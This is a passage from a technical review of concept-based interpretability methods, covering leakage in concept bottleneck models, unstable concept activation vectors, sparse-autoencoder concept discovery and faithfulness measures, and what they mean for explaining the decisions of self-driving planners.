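A unit usually outputs a number between 0 and 1, and a display that reads "cyclist" shows the user only that the number is above 0.5. Suppose the drivers in the training data brake hard for a cyclist only when the road is wet, and the vocabulary has no concept for wetness. The network could learn to output 0.9 for a cyclist on a wet road, 0.6 for a cyclist on a dry road and 0.1 when there is no cyclist. This unit detects cyclists perfectly, and if the next layer brakes hard whenever the value exceeds 0.75, the network also copies the drivers perfectly. The explanation for every hard stop will be "cyclist", with no mention of the wet road that made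 the difference.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this problem, called leakage, in a simple setting with two yes-or-no concepts, where the right answer is "yes" if either is present. When training gave little weight to the concept labels, the outputs of the first concept's unit resembled the final answer more than they resembled the first concept.

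Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which rewards a unit for containing enough information to predict its concept but does not penalize it for containing anything more. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective. The problem can get worse when each concept is a vector instead of a single number, because a vector can hold more information. In principle this applies to Rountree and colleagues' wrapper, since nothing in its design limits a concept's vector to information about that concept.

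### How training lets information through

There are three common ways to train a bottleneck, and they leave different openings.

- In *joint* training, errors in the final answer also adjust the concept units. If moving wet-road cyclists from 0.6 to 0.9 improves the answer, training will tend to move them. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes this as the output layer "shaping" the concept probabilities, which then no longer express how confident the network is that the concept is present.
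- In *sequential* training, engineers train the concept units first, then fix them and train the output layer on their predictions. The answer can't reshape the units, but the output layer can exploit differences that are already there. If spray makes the "cyclist" unit less certain, the output layer can learn to treat low certainty as a sign of rain.
- In *independent* training, the output layer learns from the true labels, which are all 0 or 1. It never sees a 0.6 or a 0.9 during training, so it has no chance to learn a code.

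Independent training still leaves the output layer responding to 0.6 and 0.9 differently when the network is running, unless someone rounds the values first. Parisini and colleagues call a network *hard* if it has both independent training and binary concepts, and they treat such networks as free of leakage by definition. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, cite a 2021 result by Mahinpei and colleagues that binary concepts do leak, though less than continuous ones. The two positions are compatible, because an output layer trained on *predicted* binary concepts can still learn from the pattern of their mistakes. (Sinha and Zhang report the same 2021 result the other way round, with binary concepts leaking more. That seems to be a slip, since a binary unit has much less room for extra information.)

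Joint training is popular because it tends to be more accurate. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the jointly trained network misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 24.0% for independent training. There is less evidence on agents, but it is fairly encouraging. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) trained agents with concept bottlenecks for a cooperative cooking game, and joint and sequential training earned about the same reward. Overwriting the jointly trained agents' concept estimates reduced their performance very slightly, which indicates a little leakage. A simulated kitchen is presumably much easier to describe with a short list of concepts than a city street.

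When a concept the task needs is missing, as with the brake lights and closing speed, a network can do better at the task by using these openings. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a network that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so training can push information about it into the "tumor grade" unit. A doctor who reads the grade then misses part of the reason for the recommendation, and one who corrects the grade may accidentally erase that information. Parisini and colleagues found in experiments that giving the concept labels more weight in training reduced this leakage but never eliminated it, and that with too much weight the networks began to fail at the task itself.

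### Measuring leakage

The simplest measure compares a network's accuracy with the best accuracy anyone could achieve from the true concept labels. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the surplus:

$$\Lambda = \max(\mathrm{ACC}_f - \mathrm{ACC}_{\text{optimal}},\, 0).$$

In the cyclist example, someone who knows only whether a cyclist is present can be right in every scene without one and in half of the scenes with one, which is 75% overall. The network is always right, so 25 percentage points of its accuracy must come from leakage. The measure can miss leakage in a network that also makes many errors, because those errors may keep its accuracy below the ceiling.

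Information theory gives a more direct measure. Makonnen and colleagues ask how much the predicted concepts $\hat c$ reveal about the right answer $y$ to someone who already knows the true concepts $c$:

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat c, c).$$

$H$ is entropy, the remaining uncertainty in bits. For the cyclist network, the true label leaves one bit of uncertainty in half of the scenes, or 0.5 bits on average. The unit's exact value removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.5 bits. For a real network, Makonnen and colleagues train two classifiers to predict $y$, one from $c$ alone and one from $c$ and $\hat c$ together, and compare their losses. They tested this on artificial data with 30 preset amounts of leakage, and the estimates mostly rose and fell with those amounts. With small datasets, a few estimates were negative, although true leakage cannot be.

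Parisini and colleagues score each unit separately. Their *concepts-task leakage* is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $I$ is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The "cyclist" unit scores about 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. A companion score does the same for information that one concept unit carries about another.

Ordinary accuracy figures may not reveal these problems. Parisini and colleagues trained two networks on pictures of simple 3D shapes, and both got every concept and every answer right. The researchers then replaced all the predicted concepts with the true values, which should have changed nothing. One network was unaffected, but the other's accuracy fell to 67 percentage points below that of an output layer trained on the true concepts. So a reader learns very little about whether a planner's concept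 units explain its decision from a developer's report that they are 99% accurate.

Users are also supposed to correct a bottleneck's mistakes by overwriting units. The usual convention is to set a unit to the 95th percentile of its normal outputs for "present" and to the 5th for "absent". In the cyclist example, a passenger who correctly confirms that there is a cyclist on a dry road would move the unit from 0.6 to about 0.9, which would overwrite its information about the road and make the car brake hard.

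A network that performs worse when given correct statements has leakage. Parisini and colleagues point out that a network that responds well to corrections may still have some. A low leakage score also doesn't show that a network's concepts explain its answers. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both of Parisini and colleagues' leakage scores to four designs. One scored almost zero because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept units carry no hidden information about the answer.

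### What happens when the leak is closed

Almudévar and colleagues tested how much unlisted information passes through a concept bottleneck by leaving facts off the concept list and then trying to read them from the units. In one dataset, each picture shows a colored object in a colored room, and the network must name the object's shape. The wall and floor colors were not on the list. The units of a network without concepts removed 45.5% of the uncertainty about these colors, beyond what the true concepts explained. A concept bottleneck reduced this to 18.1%. It also retained information about the room's orientation, which was irrelevant to the answer. On bird photographs, the figure was 3.8% with or without a bottleneck.

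Their remedy adds a penalty that pulls each unit toward one fixed value when its concept is present and another when it is absent, which removes differences such as 0.6 versus 0.9. At full strength, the penalty removed all the measured leakage in the colored-room pictures, but accuracy fell from 100% to 30.1%. On the bird photographs, with about half of the attribute groups on the list, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%.

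Almudévar and colleagues argue that such a drop in accuracy should not count against the method. The drop is also useful for judging explanations. The original network named every shape correctly, but the listed concepts support only about 30% accuracy, so most of its correct answers depended on something the display could not show.

The mildest penalty cut the measured leakage about wall and floor color to 2.5%, yet accuracy on the colored-room pictures stayed at 100%, an odd result that gets little discussion in the paper. Information about the shape must still have been leaking, and a test for wall and floor color does not measure that. A leakage test that looks for particular missing facts can therefore have the same weakness as the explanations it checks, because it also covers only what is on a list.

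Three other methods address the same problem. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) trains the network directly against a version of the concepts-task score. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses an information penalty, and accuracy then rose each time a simulated user corrected another group of concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues let the designer specify which concepts may influence which answers, so that "T-shirt", for example, depends on a single concept. A planner's designer could use this to stop "clear skies" from affecting the steering.

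The accuracy lost to these remedies depends mainly on what the list of concepts leaves out. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, switching from continuous to binary concepts lowered accuracy on bird photographs only from 67.5% to 67.3%. A bird's attributes nearly determine its species, but nobody has a list of concepts that comes as close to determining what a car should do in traffic.

### Units that respond to the wrong part of the image

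A concept unit can be free of leakage and still get its value from the wrong part of the image. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2025), Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested whether concept units respond only to the part of an image that shows the concept, a property they call *locality*.

The experiments began with artificial pictures with one to eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The concepts were statements such as "the shape on the left is a square". The positions were independent, so the shape on the right gave no information about the one on the left. All the networks learned the concepts perfectly. The experimenters then left the position relevant to a concept alone and searched for changes elsewhere in the picture that would alter the output of that concept's unit the most. On average they could move it by at least 0.4 on a scale from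 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Deeper networks did worse even when they had no more parameters than shallow ones.

These are worst-case changes, unlike anything a camera would record, so the result is better evidence of fragility than of everyday behavior. A second test used only real examples and measured the largest difference in the unit's output between two pictures with the same true value for a concept. Networks did much better on this test when the training data contained more combinations of concepts. With half of the available combinations, the difference fell to 0.06 for the artificial shapes and 0.14 for two sets of photographs.

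The third test seems the most relevant to a driver reading a display. Raman and colleagues blacked out the part of a photograph that showed a concept and, for comparison, a part that showed a different one. In the bird photographs, hiding the part that showed the concept changed the unit's output by 0.113 on average, and hiding a different part changed it by 0.107. The network still predicted the color of a bird's tail when the tail was completely covered, evidently by inferring it from the head and body. The gap was wider on everyday scenes with objects such as bowls and spoons (0.144 against 0.095).

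Koh and colleagues' majority-vote labels encourage this, because a unit that recognizes the species from its head will match the tail-color label every time. Raman and colleagues prove more generally that if a concept correlates strongly enough with others, a unit can predict it accurately without using any evidence of the concept itself. Newer designs did not clearly help. One that represents each concept as a probability distribution hardly reacted to hiding either part of a bird (0.008 and 0.007), so it is less sensitive to irrelevant changes but also barely responds to losing the relevant evidence.

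The same can happen in a driving network. Stopped vehicles often come with traffic cones, hazard lights and a queue in the next lane, and the unit for "stopped vehicle" could activate in response to any of these. The displayed concept would then usually be correct, but it would be wrong when a road crew has left and its cones are still there. Raman and colleagues recommend training on varied combinations of concepts, which for driving would mean finding or simulating scenes that have cones or stopped vehicles but not both.

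### The case for allowing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real concept vocabularies are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can anticipate every concept a task will need. A network that uses only the listed concepts will then be inaccurate, and people won't use it. The paper recommends controlling where the extra information goes instead.

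One way is to give it a separate path through a *side channel*, or residual channel, which is a set of unnamed units that feed the output layer alongside the named ones. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) notes that the output layer could come to rely on the side channel alone. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) notes that a side channel can also duplicate information the concepts already hold, so that correcting a concept has less effect than it should.

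Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* when it meets two conditions. Let $R$ be the unnamed information, $C$ the true concepts, $X$ the input and $Y$ the right answer. The first condition, *sufficiency*, is

$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C),$$

which means that $R$ contains everything useful in the input that the concepts leave out. The second, *localization*, requires that the information about each listed concept sit in the part of the network that a user overwrites when correcting it. To encourage both, he adds a term to training that overwrites all the concepts with their true values and penalizes the network if its answer is then wrong.

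He tested this on bird photographs with only 22 of the usual 112 attributes and a side channel of 500 unnamed units. This network identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck without a side channel. The two recognized the concepts about equally well. The side-channel network also improved when a user corrected its concepts, and it seemed to use them much as the plain bottleneck did. For each species, he compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each network's output layer, and on average 4.3 of the five matched. Two plain bottlenecks trained from different random starting points matched on 4.5. Training the side-channel network without the extra training term lowered its average to 2.0.

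This is good evidence that a leaky network can remain accurate and correctable, but weaker evidence that its concepts explain its answers. The 26-point gap in accuracy comes from information outside the 22 listed concepts, and a user looking at those concepts can't tell which answers depended on it. (A later section covers attempts to measure how much such information contributes to individual driving decisions.) The overlap in weights shows that the listed concepts play a similar role in both networks, but not how large a role the other 500 units play.

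Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but replies that a network without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either when the vocabulary is incomplete. That doesn't seem quite right. If the output depends only on binary concept values, those values account for the output even when it is wrong, though they can't account for the right answer. He is surely correct that the leaky network is the better choice for someone who wants the most accurate bird identifier. But someone investigating why a car braked needs to know what produced that decision, and a partial explanation helps only if it is labeled as partial.

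### Corrections that do harm

In October 2026, a group that included Espinosa Zarlenga found a problem with the idea of benign leakage. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, observe that his training term checks what happens when a user corrects *every* concept. Real users correct a few. They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts $S$ as the resulting change in average error,

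$$\eta(S) = \mathcal{R}_S - \mathcal{R}_\varnothing,$$

where $\mathcal{R}_S$ is the network's average loss after the correction and $\mathcal{R}_\varnothing$ its loss before. They prove that $\eta$ can be as large as one likes even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly.

A correction changes the concept units but not the side channel. Suppose that a network tends to miss cyclists in fog, and its side channel carries a signal for fog. In training, the output layer learned to slow down whenever it received "no cyclist" together with the fog signal. If it never received "cyclist" together with that signal, training did not determine how it should respond. A passenger who points out the cyclist creates this combination, and the car may slow down less than it would have without the correction.

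Verghese and colleagues looked for such effects in bird photographs, using 80 lists of 50 concepts. For each list, they corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, correcting all 50 concepts did no harm on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the network did worse at some point than it had before any corrections. Adding a second training term, which penalizes any single correction that increases the loss, reduced this to 51.4% with almost no change in accuracy. Harm was more common when the concepts explained less of the answer.

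The 91.2% counts any increase in loss, however small, so it makes the problem sound worse than it is. At the worst point in each order, the loss averaged 0.0054 above its starting value, and the second term cut that to 0.0004. By comparison, a network trained with neither term was worse by 0.0198 even after all 50 corrections. These figures are averages over many pictures, so the harm can be larger in particular cases. Random orders also include combinations that a sensible user would never create, such as correcting a bird's throat color while leaving a contradictory crown color in place.

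*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* offers a way to avoid those contradictions. Its network learns typical combinations of concepts, such as black wings with a black body. When a user corrects one concept, the network gives more weight to the combinations that agree with the correction,

$$\pi_k' \propto \pi_k L_k,$$

where $\pi_k$ is the original probability of combination $k$ and $L_k$ is the probability of the corrected values under it. The other concepts then shift to match. This made corrections more effective than in competing designs on all four datasets in the study. Its output layer receives only binary concepts, though, so the study does not show whether the same update would work for a network with a side channel, where the unnamed units would still describe the scene as it looked before the correction.

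## Experiments that change the concept set or its labelled examples

Anyone who wants to explain a finished network in terms of concepts has to supply a list of concepts and a set of labeled examples. Neither is part of the network. If researchers leave the network alone and replace one set of examples with another, a faithful explanation should therefore stay much the same. Most tests of this use image classifiers. They bear on planners because probes and concept vectors for a planner come from the same procedure, with driving scenes in place of photographs. (A later section covers simulator experiments that change a controller's vocabulary.)

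### Two datasets, two explanations

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) is the founding study. It explains a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and hockey arenas. It does so once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images), both public collections of photographs with labeled objects.

The simplest of their three methods was a regression that predicts the network's output from the labels on each picture, with a penalty that keeps the list of concepts short. With ADE20k, the top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. For "cornfield", the concepts changed from field, plant, sky and streetlight to tire, sky, dog, water and signboard. Some of these differences arise because the two datasets don't label the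 same things. But Pascal does label "grandstand", and that concept appeared in the explanation of a car showroom.

The second method, NetDissect, names individual units of a network after the labeled objects that activate them. Of 123 units, 60 got very different names from the two collections. One was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal, and another changed from "washer" to "bicycle". Because a unit can respond to several things, Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether the two names could both be partly right. They found that the name from one collection usually scored below NetDissect's threshold in the other.

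The third method, TCAV, produced two vectors, one from each collection, for each of 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the two collections combined. The average cosine similarity between a concept's two vectors was about 0.08, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Both sets of vectors still detected their concepts well. A picture containing the concept scored higher than a picture without it 92% of the time on average with the ADE20k vectors, and 88% with the Pascal vectors.

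Two classifiers can both detect the same concept well even if their vectors are almost perpendicular. Suppose two units in a planner both switch on whenever a stopped vehicle is ahead, but only the first affects braking. A classifier can detect stopped vehicles by using the first unit, with the vector $(1,0)$, or the second, with the vector $(0,1)$. Small differences between example sets, such as which unit misfires less often, can determine which unit the classifier uses. Braking is sensitive only to the first vector, so TCAV would attribute braking to the concept with one example set but not with the other.

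Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is a difference in what the collections contain. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. They recommend using examples that resemble the network's training data, which for a planner would mean driving logs from the same fleet and cities. This should make explanations more stable, but if brake lights and closing speed nearly always occur together in the logs, examples from those logs can't separate them. Separating them requires unusual scenes, and following the recommendation would mean avoiding those.

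### Concepts that are harder to recognize than the answer

Explaining "bedroom" in terms of "bed" seems to assume that the network first recognizes beds and then infers the bedroom from them. To test whether this is plausible, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognize the concepts. They scored the classifiers by normalized average precision, which allows rare and common categories to be compared fairly. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they were supposed to explain. For the bird photographs in Koh and colleagues' experiments, the medians were 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species.

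They also compared ten scenes with the five concepts that an existing method ranked as most important for each. For every scene, at least one of these concepts was harder to recognize than the scene itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its five concepts ranged from 39.9% (toilet) to 9.6% (screen door).

They conclude that a concept must be easy to learn for an explanation that uses it to be correct, which goes a little too far. An entire network was trained to recognize the scenes, but only a linear classifier on top of a finished network was trained to recognize the concepts. A network can also combine weak signals. Three independent detectors that are each right 70% of the time are right 78% of the time by majority vote, so a network might recognize bathrooms from toilets, showers and bathtubs without recognizing any of them reliably. Still, the comparison is easy to make and can warn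 of a wrong explanation. If a probe for "double-parked vehicle" does much worse than a probe that predicts the planner's braking directly, the planner may well be braking for some other reason.

### How many concepts people can use

A longer list of concepts leaves out fewer causes, but people have to read it. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw ten pictures, marked which of the listed concepts were present, and guessed which of four scenes the network had chosen. The interface converted their marks into a score for each scene. A comparison group got ten example pictures per scene instead of concepts.

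| Explanation | Concepts in the picture that people found | Median time per picture | Correct guesses of the network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | none listed | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Random guessing would give 25%, so all four groups learned something, but the concepts added almost nothing to what people learned from examples. The standard deviations across participants for correct guesses were 22 to 30 percentage points, so the small differences in the last column mean little. The task was also easier than real use, because the experimenters showed only pictures where the explanation, applied to the true labels, gave the same answer as the network.

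When asked to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Existing methods used 112 to 1,197 concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32.

A driving display selects the active concepts, so a passenger doesn't have to search for them. But someone checking the display's accuracy has to do what these participants did, and 17 seconds is a very long time to spend on that in traffic.

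### Concept vectors that change with the setup

Even with the concept examples fixed, TCAV depends on the random pictures it compares them with. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove that under mild conditions the vector $\beta_N$ from $N$ random pictures settles toward a limit $\beta_\infty$:

$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N - \beta_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma).$$

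Its variance therefore falls as $1/N$, and using four times as many pictures halves the typical error.

Even so, the TCAV score can stay unstable, because it counts only the *sign* of each sensitivity. If a planner's braking doesn't respond to a concept in many scenes, the sensitivity in those scenes should be zero. The random draw will make it slightly positive or negative, and the score gives these small values the same weight as large ones. *α-TCAV* (2026) also notes that steadier vectors don't necessarily give steadier scores. Averaging over $s$ separate draws reduces the variance as $1/s$. None of this would remove the disagreement between ADE20k and Pascal, because the limit $\beta_\infty$ depends on the concept examples and on where the random pictures come from.

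The choice of layer matters as well. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, asked when a vector $v_1$ in one layer could have exactly the same effect as a vector $v_2$ in a later one. If $f$ is the computation between the two layers, this requires

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

for every activation $a$. They prove that it can hold only if $f$ is linear apart from a part that repeats with period $v_1$, which is very unlikely in a real network. A common building block, $f(a) = \max(a, 0)$, already breaks the rule: adding 1 raises the output by 1 when $a = 2$ and by nothing when $a = -2$.

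Nicolson and colleagues generated pictures of simple shapes with known colors and textures, and trained networks on classes such as "solid red squares". A cross should count against that class, but in TCAV's results it counted in favor at one layer and against at the next, even though the concept classifiers were over 93% accurate at both. Such clear splits were uncommon. However, for 23% of the concept-class pairs in these pictures, and 14% in a network trained on ordinary photographs, the direction of the effect in at least a quarter of the layers differed from that in the rest.

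A concept's vector can also encode other concepts, which Nicolson and colleagues call *entanglement*. They trained one network on pictures where every combination of color, shape and texture was equally likely, and another on pictures where only triangles could be red. For the class "striped triangles", only stripes and triangles had high TCAV scores in the first network. In the second, "red" also scored high, although color was not part of the class definition.

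Nicolson and colleagues call this score misleading, since the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles, whatever their color. The network therefore doesn't *need* red, but it could still treat red as extra evidence for a triangle, which would be sensible if only triangles are red. A picture of a red striped square would show whether it does, but their second dataset had none. An investigator has the same problem with cones and stopped vehicles when a planner is trained on ordinary traffic.

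Concept vectors depend heavily on their negative examples, which are meant to show what the concept is not. Nicolson and colleagues trained vectors for the signs that dermatologists use to recognize melanoma. With random skin images as negative examples, accuracy was only 50–65%. With images that experts had marked as lacking the sign, it rose to 60–75%, but vectors with opposite meanings, such as "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures", often became the most similar to each other. Presumably both vectors mostly encoded the appearance of their shared negative examples. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of vectors could support a meaningful TCAV score.

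A concept vector can also depend on where the concept appears in the example pictures. When the pictures had stripes only on the left, the vector came to represent "stripes on the left". A "cyclist" vector trained on scenes with cyclists along the right-hand curb could acquire a similar bias, which matters because the right plan can depend on which side the cyclist is on. The work's closest link to planning is its list of earlier studies that could have benefited from such checks. For one of these, a 2022 study of chess concepts in the game-playing system AlphaZero, Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking both entanglement and position.

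### Causes that nobody thought to list

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to rely on known spurious cues. In one case, they added a hospital's tag to every hand x-ray of a child before puberty and trained a network to estimate bone age. In other cases, the cue was a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on its cue only if adding the cue to other images switched the network's answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time.

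TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when they were on the concept list, but it struggled with the blur even when that was listed. When the list held only legitimate medical concepts, the scores for a flawed network were statistically indistinguishable from those for a sound one, though this does not prove that there was no difference. An engineer who had not thought to list hospital tags would have seen an explanation like that of a sound network.

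Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some participants were warned that the network might rely on a spurious cue. Only the group given both the warning and TCAV explanations rejected the flawed network, with a median rating of 2. People who had the warning but no explanation gave it a 4.

The result is less encouraging for TCAV than it appears, because the warning seems to have made people more suspicious of both networks instead of better at telling them apart. With TCAV but no warning, people gave the sound network a median of 4 and the flawed one a 3. With the warning, the medians were 3 and 2, so the gap was the same, though medians on a coarse scale could hide a small change. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues for a different way of measuring whether explanations reveal unknown cues,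 and by that measure some of them may.

### Discovering concepts in the network

An obvious response is to stop supplying the list and find the concepts in the network's activations. The most popular tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few building blocks at a time. It converts an activation vector $x$ into a list of strengths $u$ and then back into an approximation of $x$:

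$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad x \approx uV.$$

Each row of $V$ is a direction in the network's activations, and $V$ usually has many more rows than $x$ has entries. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction while forcing most of the strengths in $u$ to zero, either with a penalty or by keeping only the few largest. This is meant to make each direction stand for one recognizable thing.

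This method needs no concept labels, so it could in principle reveal a planner's reliance on closing speed even if nobody had thought to look for it. But the result would be labelled something like "direction 4,071", and someone would have to work out what it represents. Researchers usually do this by collecting the inputs that activate the direction most and having a person or a language model describe what they share.

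Naming discovered concepts brings back much of the judgment that discovery was meant to remove. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out in their survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, that the names depend on the prompt and on the model that writes them, and are often too broad. They describe an early large-scale attempt from 2023, in which Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to name all 307,200 neurons of an older language model, GPT-2 XL. Bills and colleagues then scored each name by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activity from the name alone and correlating the prediction with the real activity. Only about 1,000 names scored 0.8 or higher.

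Newer models presumably write better names, and single neurons are harder to name than an autoencoder's directions because they often respond to several unrelated things. But the best inputs for a direction can mislead any namer. If the twenty scenes that activate it most all show a stopped van with its hazard lights on, a person and a language model may both settle on "stopped van" when the direction responds to the lights. (Descriptions that a driving model writes about its own decisions are a different matter, which a later section takes up.)

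### Do discovered concepts reproduce the output?

Before naming the discovered concepts, one can check whether they account for what the network computes. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that earlier checks were too generous. Many of them use a *surrogate*, a second calculation meant to recover the network's output from the explanation. For their completeness score, for instance, Yeh and colleagues train a small network to serve as $g$. A person reading the explanation has no such network, so a good score may be due more to the surrogate than to the concepts.

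Their own measure, SURF, allows only multiplication and addition:

1. Take the activations $h$ that enter the network's final layer.
2. For each output $i$, use the explanation method's own procedure $P$ to convert $h$ into strengths for its $K$ concepts.
3. Multiply each strength by the importance $\alpha_{i,k}$ that the method assigns to that concept, and add up the results:

$$\hat y_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{i,k}\, P(h; V_i)_k.$$

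4. Compare $\hat y$ with the network's real outputs $y$ across *all* classes. One metric is the average absolute difference. The other converts both into probabilities and takes $\tfrac12\sum_i |p_i - \hat p_i|$, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

To test the measures, Kumar and Ahuja scored three explanations whose correct ranking they already knew. The best was the network's final layer, written as concepts and importances. The second had randomized importances, and the third had both randomized importances and randomized concepts.

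| Explanation | Yeh and colleagues' surrogate: top answers matched | ICE's surrogate: top answers matched | SURF: probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own weights | 9.0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 9.0% | 100% | 0.862 |
| Everything random | 97.6% | 3.3% | 0.883 |

ICE is an earlier discovery method with its own measure. Neither older surrogate uses the importances, so randomizing them has no effect on either. The first column's ranking is nearly reversed, presumably because the small network trained badly on the perfect explanation. Yeh and colleagues' definition uses the best possible $g$, which would have avoided this problem. SURF ranks the explanations correctly, but its perfect score in the top row is guaranteed because its formula copies the form of the final layer.

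Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven discovery methods, allowing five concepts per output. On photographs of 101 kinds of object, sparse autoencoders did best, with a probability error of 0.195, meaning that about a fifth of the probability was on the wrong classes. The next best method scored 0.384, and several scored above 0.85. One of those, CRAFT, matched the network's top answer 90.6% of the time despite an error of 0.878.

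That gap matters for planners that score candidate trajectories, because a surrogate can correctly identify the top-scoring trajectory and still get its margin over every alternative wrong.

In the task most like steering or braking, a network estimated a single number, a person's age, from a photograph. The autoencoder's reconstruction differed from the network's own estimate by 3.67 years on average, compared with 32.6 years for the only other applicable method. Adding concepts didn't reliably help. On the object photographs, the autoencoders improved at first and then fluctuated, while some other methods got worse.

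SURF covers only the last layer, so it can't show how a planner computed the activations that enter that layer. It also measures how well concepts reproduce outputs on test images. Merely correlated concepts, like the brake lights in the earlier example, can reproduce them too, so a low SURF error doesn't show that an explanation identifies the cause, although a high error shows that it is inadequate.

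### Contributions that add up exactly

Approximation errors disappear if the network really does compute its answer from the discovered concepts. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, insert a sparse autoencoder into an image classifier and pass only the rebuilt activations on to the later layers. The classifier is a *B-cos network*, which has no constant terms and whose layers compute

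$$(\hat w \cdot x)\,|\cos(x, \hat w)|^{B-1},$$

where $\hat w$ is a weight vector of length 1. For any given input, the cosine is just a number, so each layer acts as a weighted sum, and so does the whole stack. The score for a class is then exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions. In one picture of a school bus, a "yellow" concept supplied 4.3% of the score.

The autoencoders had 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, with 8 to 32 active at each position in the image. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, fell by less than 3%. Deleting concepts in order of contribution lowered scores faster than deleting them in the order given by older estimates of importance. Thirty-eight volunteers rated the concepts well above the network's ordinary channels for interpretability.

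Exact contributions can still mislead, because the weights change with the input. In a single layer with $B = 2$, $\hat w = (1, 0)$ and $x = (1, 1)$, the output is $1 \times 0.71 = 0.71$, all of it credited to the first entry. Removing the second entry, whose contribution was zero, aligns the input exactly with $\hat w$ and raises the output to 1. If the second entry were "clear lane to the left" and the output were braking, the breakdown would assign no contribution to the clear lane, and only an intervention would reveal that the car brakes harder without it.

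FaCT's concepts need names too. The researchers examined a basketball picture that the network misclassified as volleyball, and found four concepts that contributed to both answers, which they named ball, jersey, person with shirt, and limbs. An automatic naming tool's best suggestions, out of three for each concept, were "balls", "jerseys", "rugby" and "flexible". The contributions are equally exact under either set of names. An engineer who wanted to use FaCT for a planner would also have to build the planner with it, because it cannot explain a network that is already on the road.

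### Sets of concepts that suffice

Most of these methods score concepts one at a time, which fails when causes can substitute for each other. Suppose a planner brakes for either a stopped vehicle or a cyclist ahead, and both are present. The planner still brakes if either one alone is removed, so neither appears to matter.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, look for sets of concepts instead. An *abductive* explanation is a minimal set (one from which no concept can be dropped) that preserves the decision when every other concept on the list is erased from the activations. A *contrastive* explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the decision. In the example, {stopped vehicle} and {cyclist} are both abductive explanations, and {stopped vehicle, cyclist} is the only contrastive one.

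The experiments start from a fixed list of 150 to 300 words. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, converts each word into a vector, and a linear map connects CLIP's activations to those of the classifier under study. A search then tries different sets of concepts, erasing them and checking the classifier's output.

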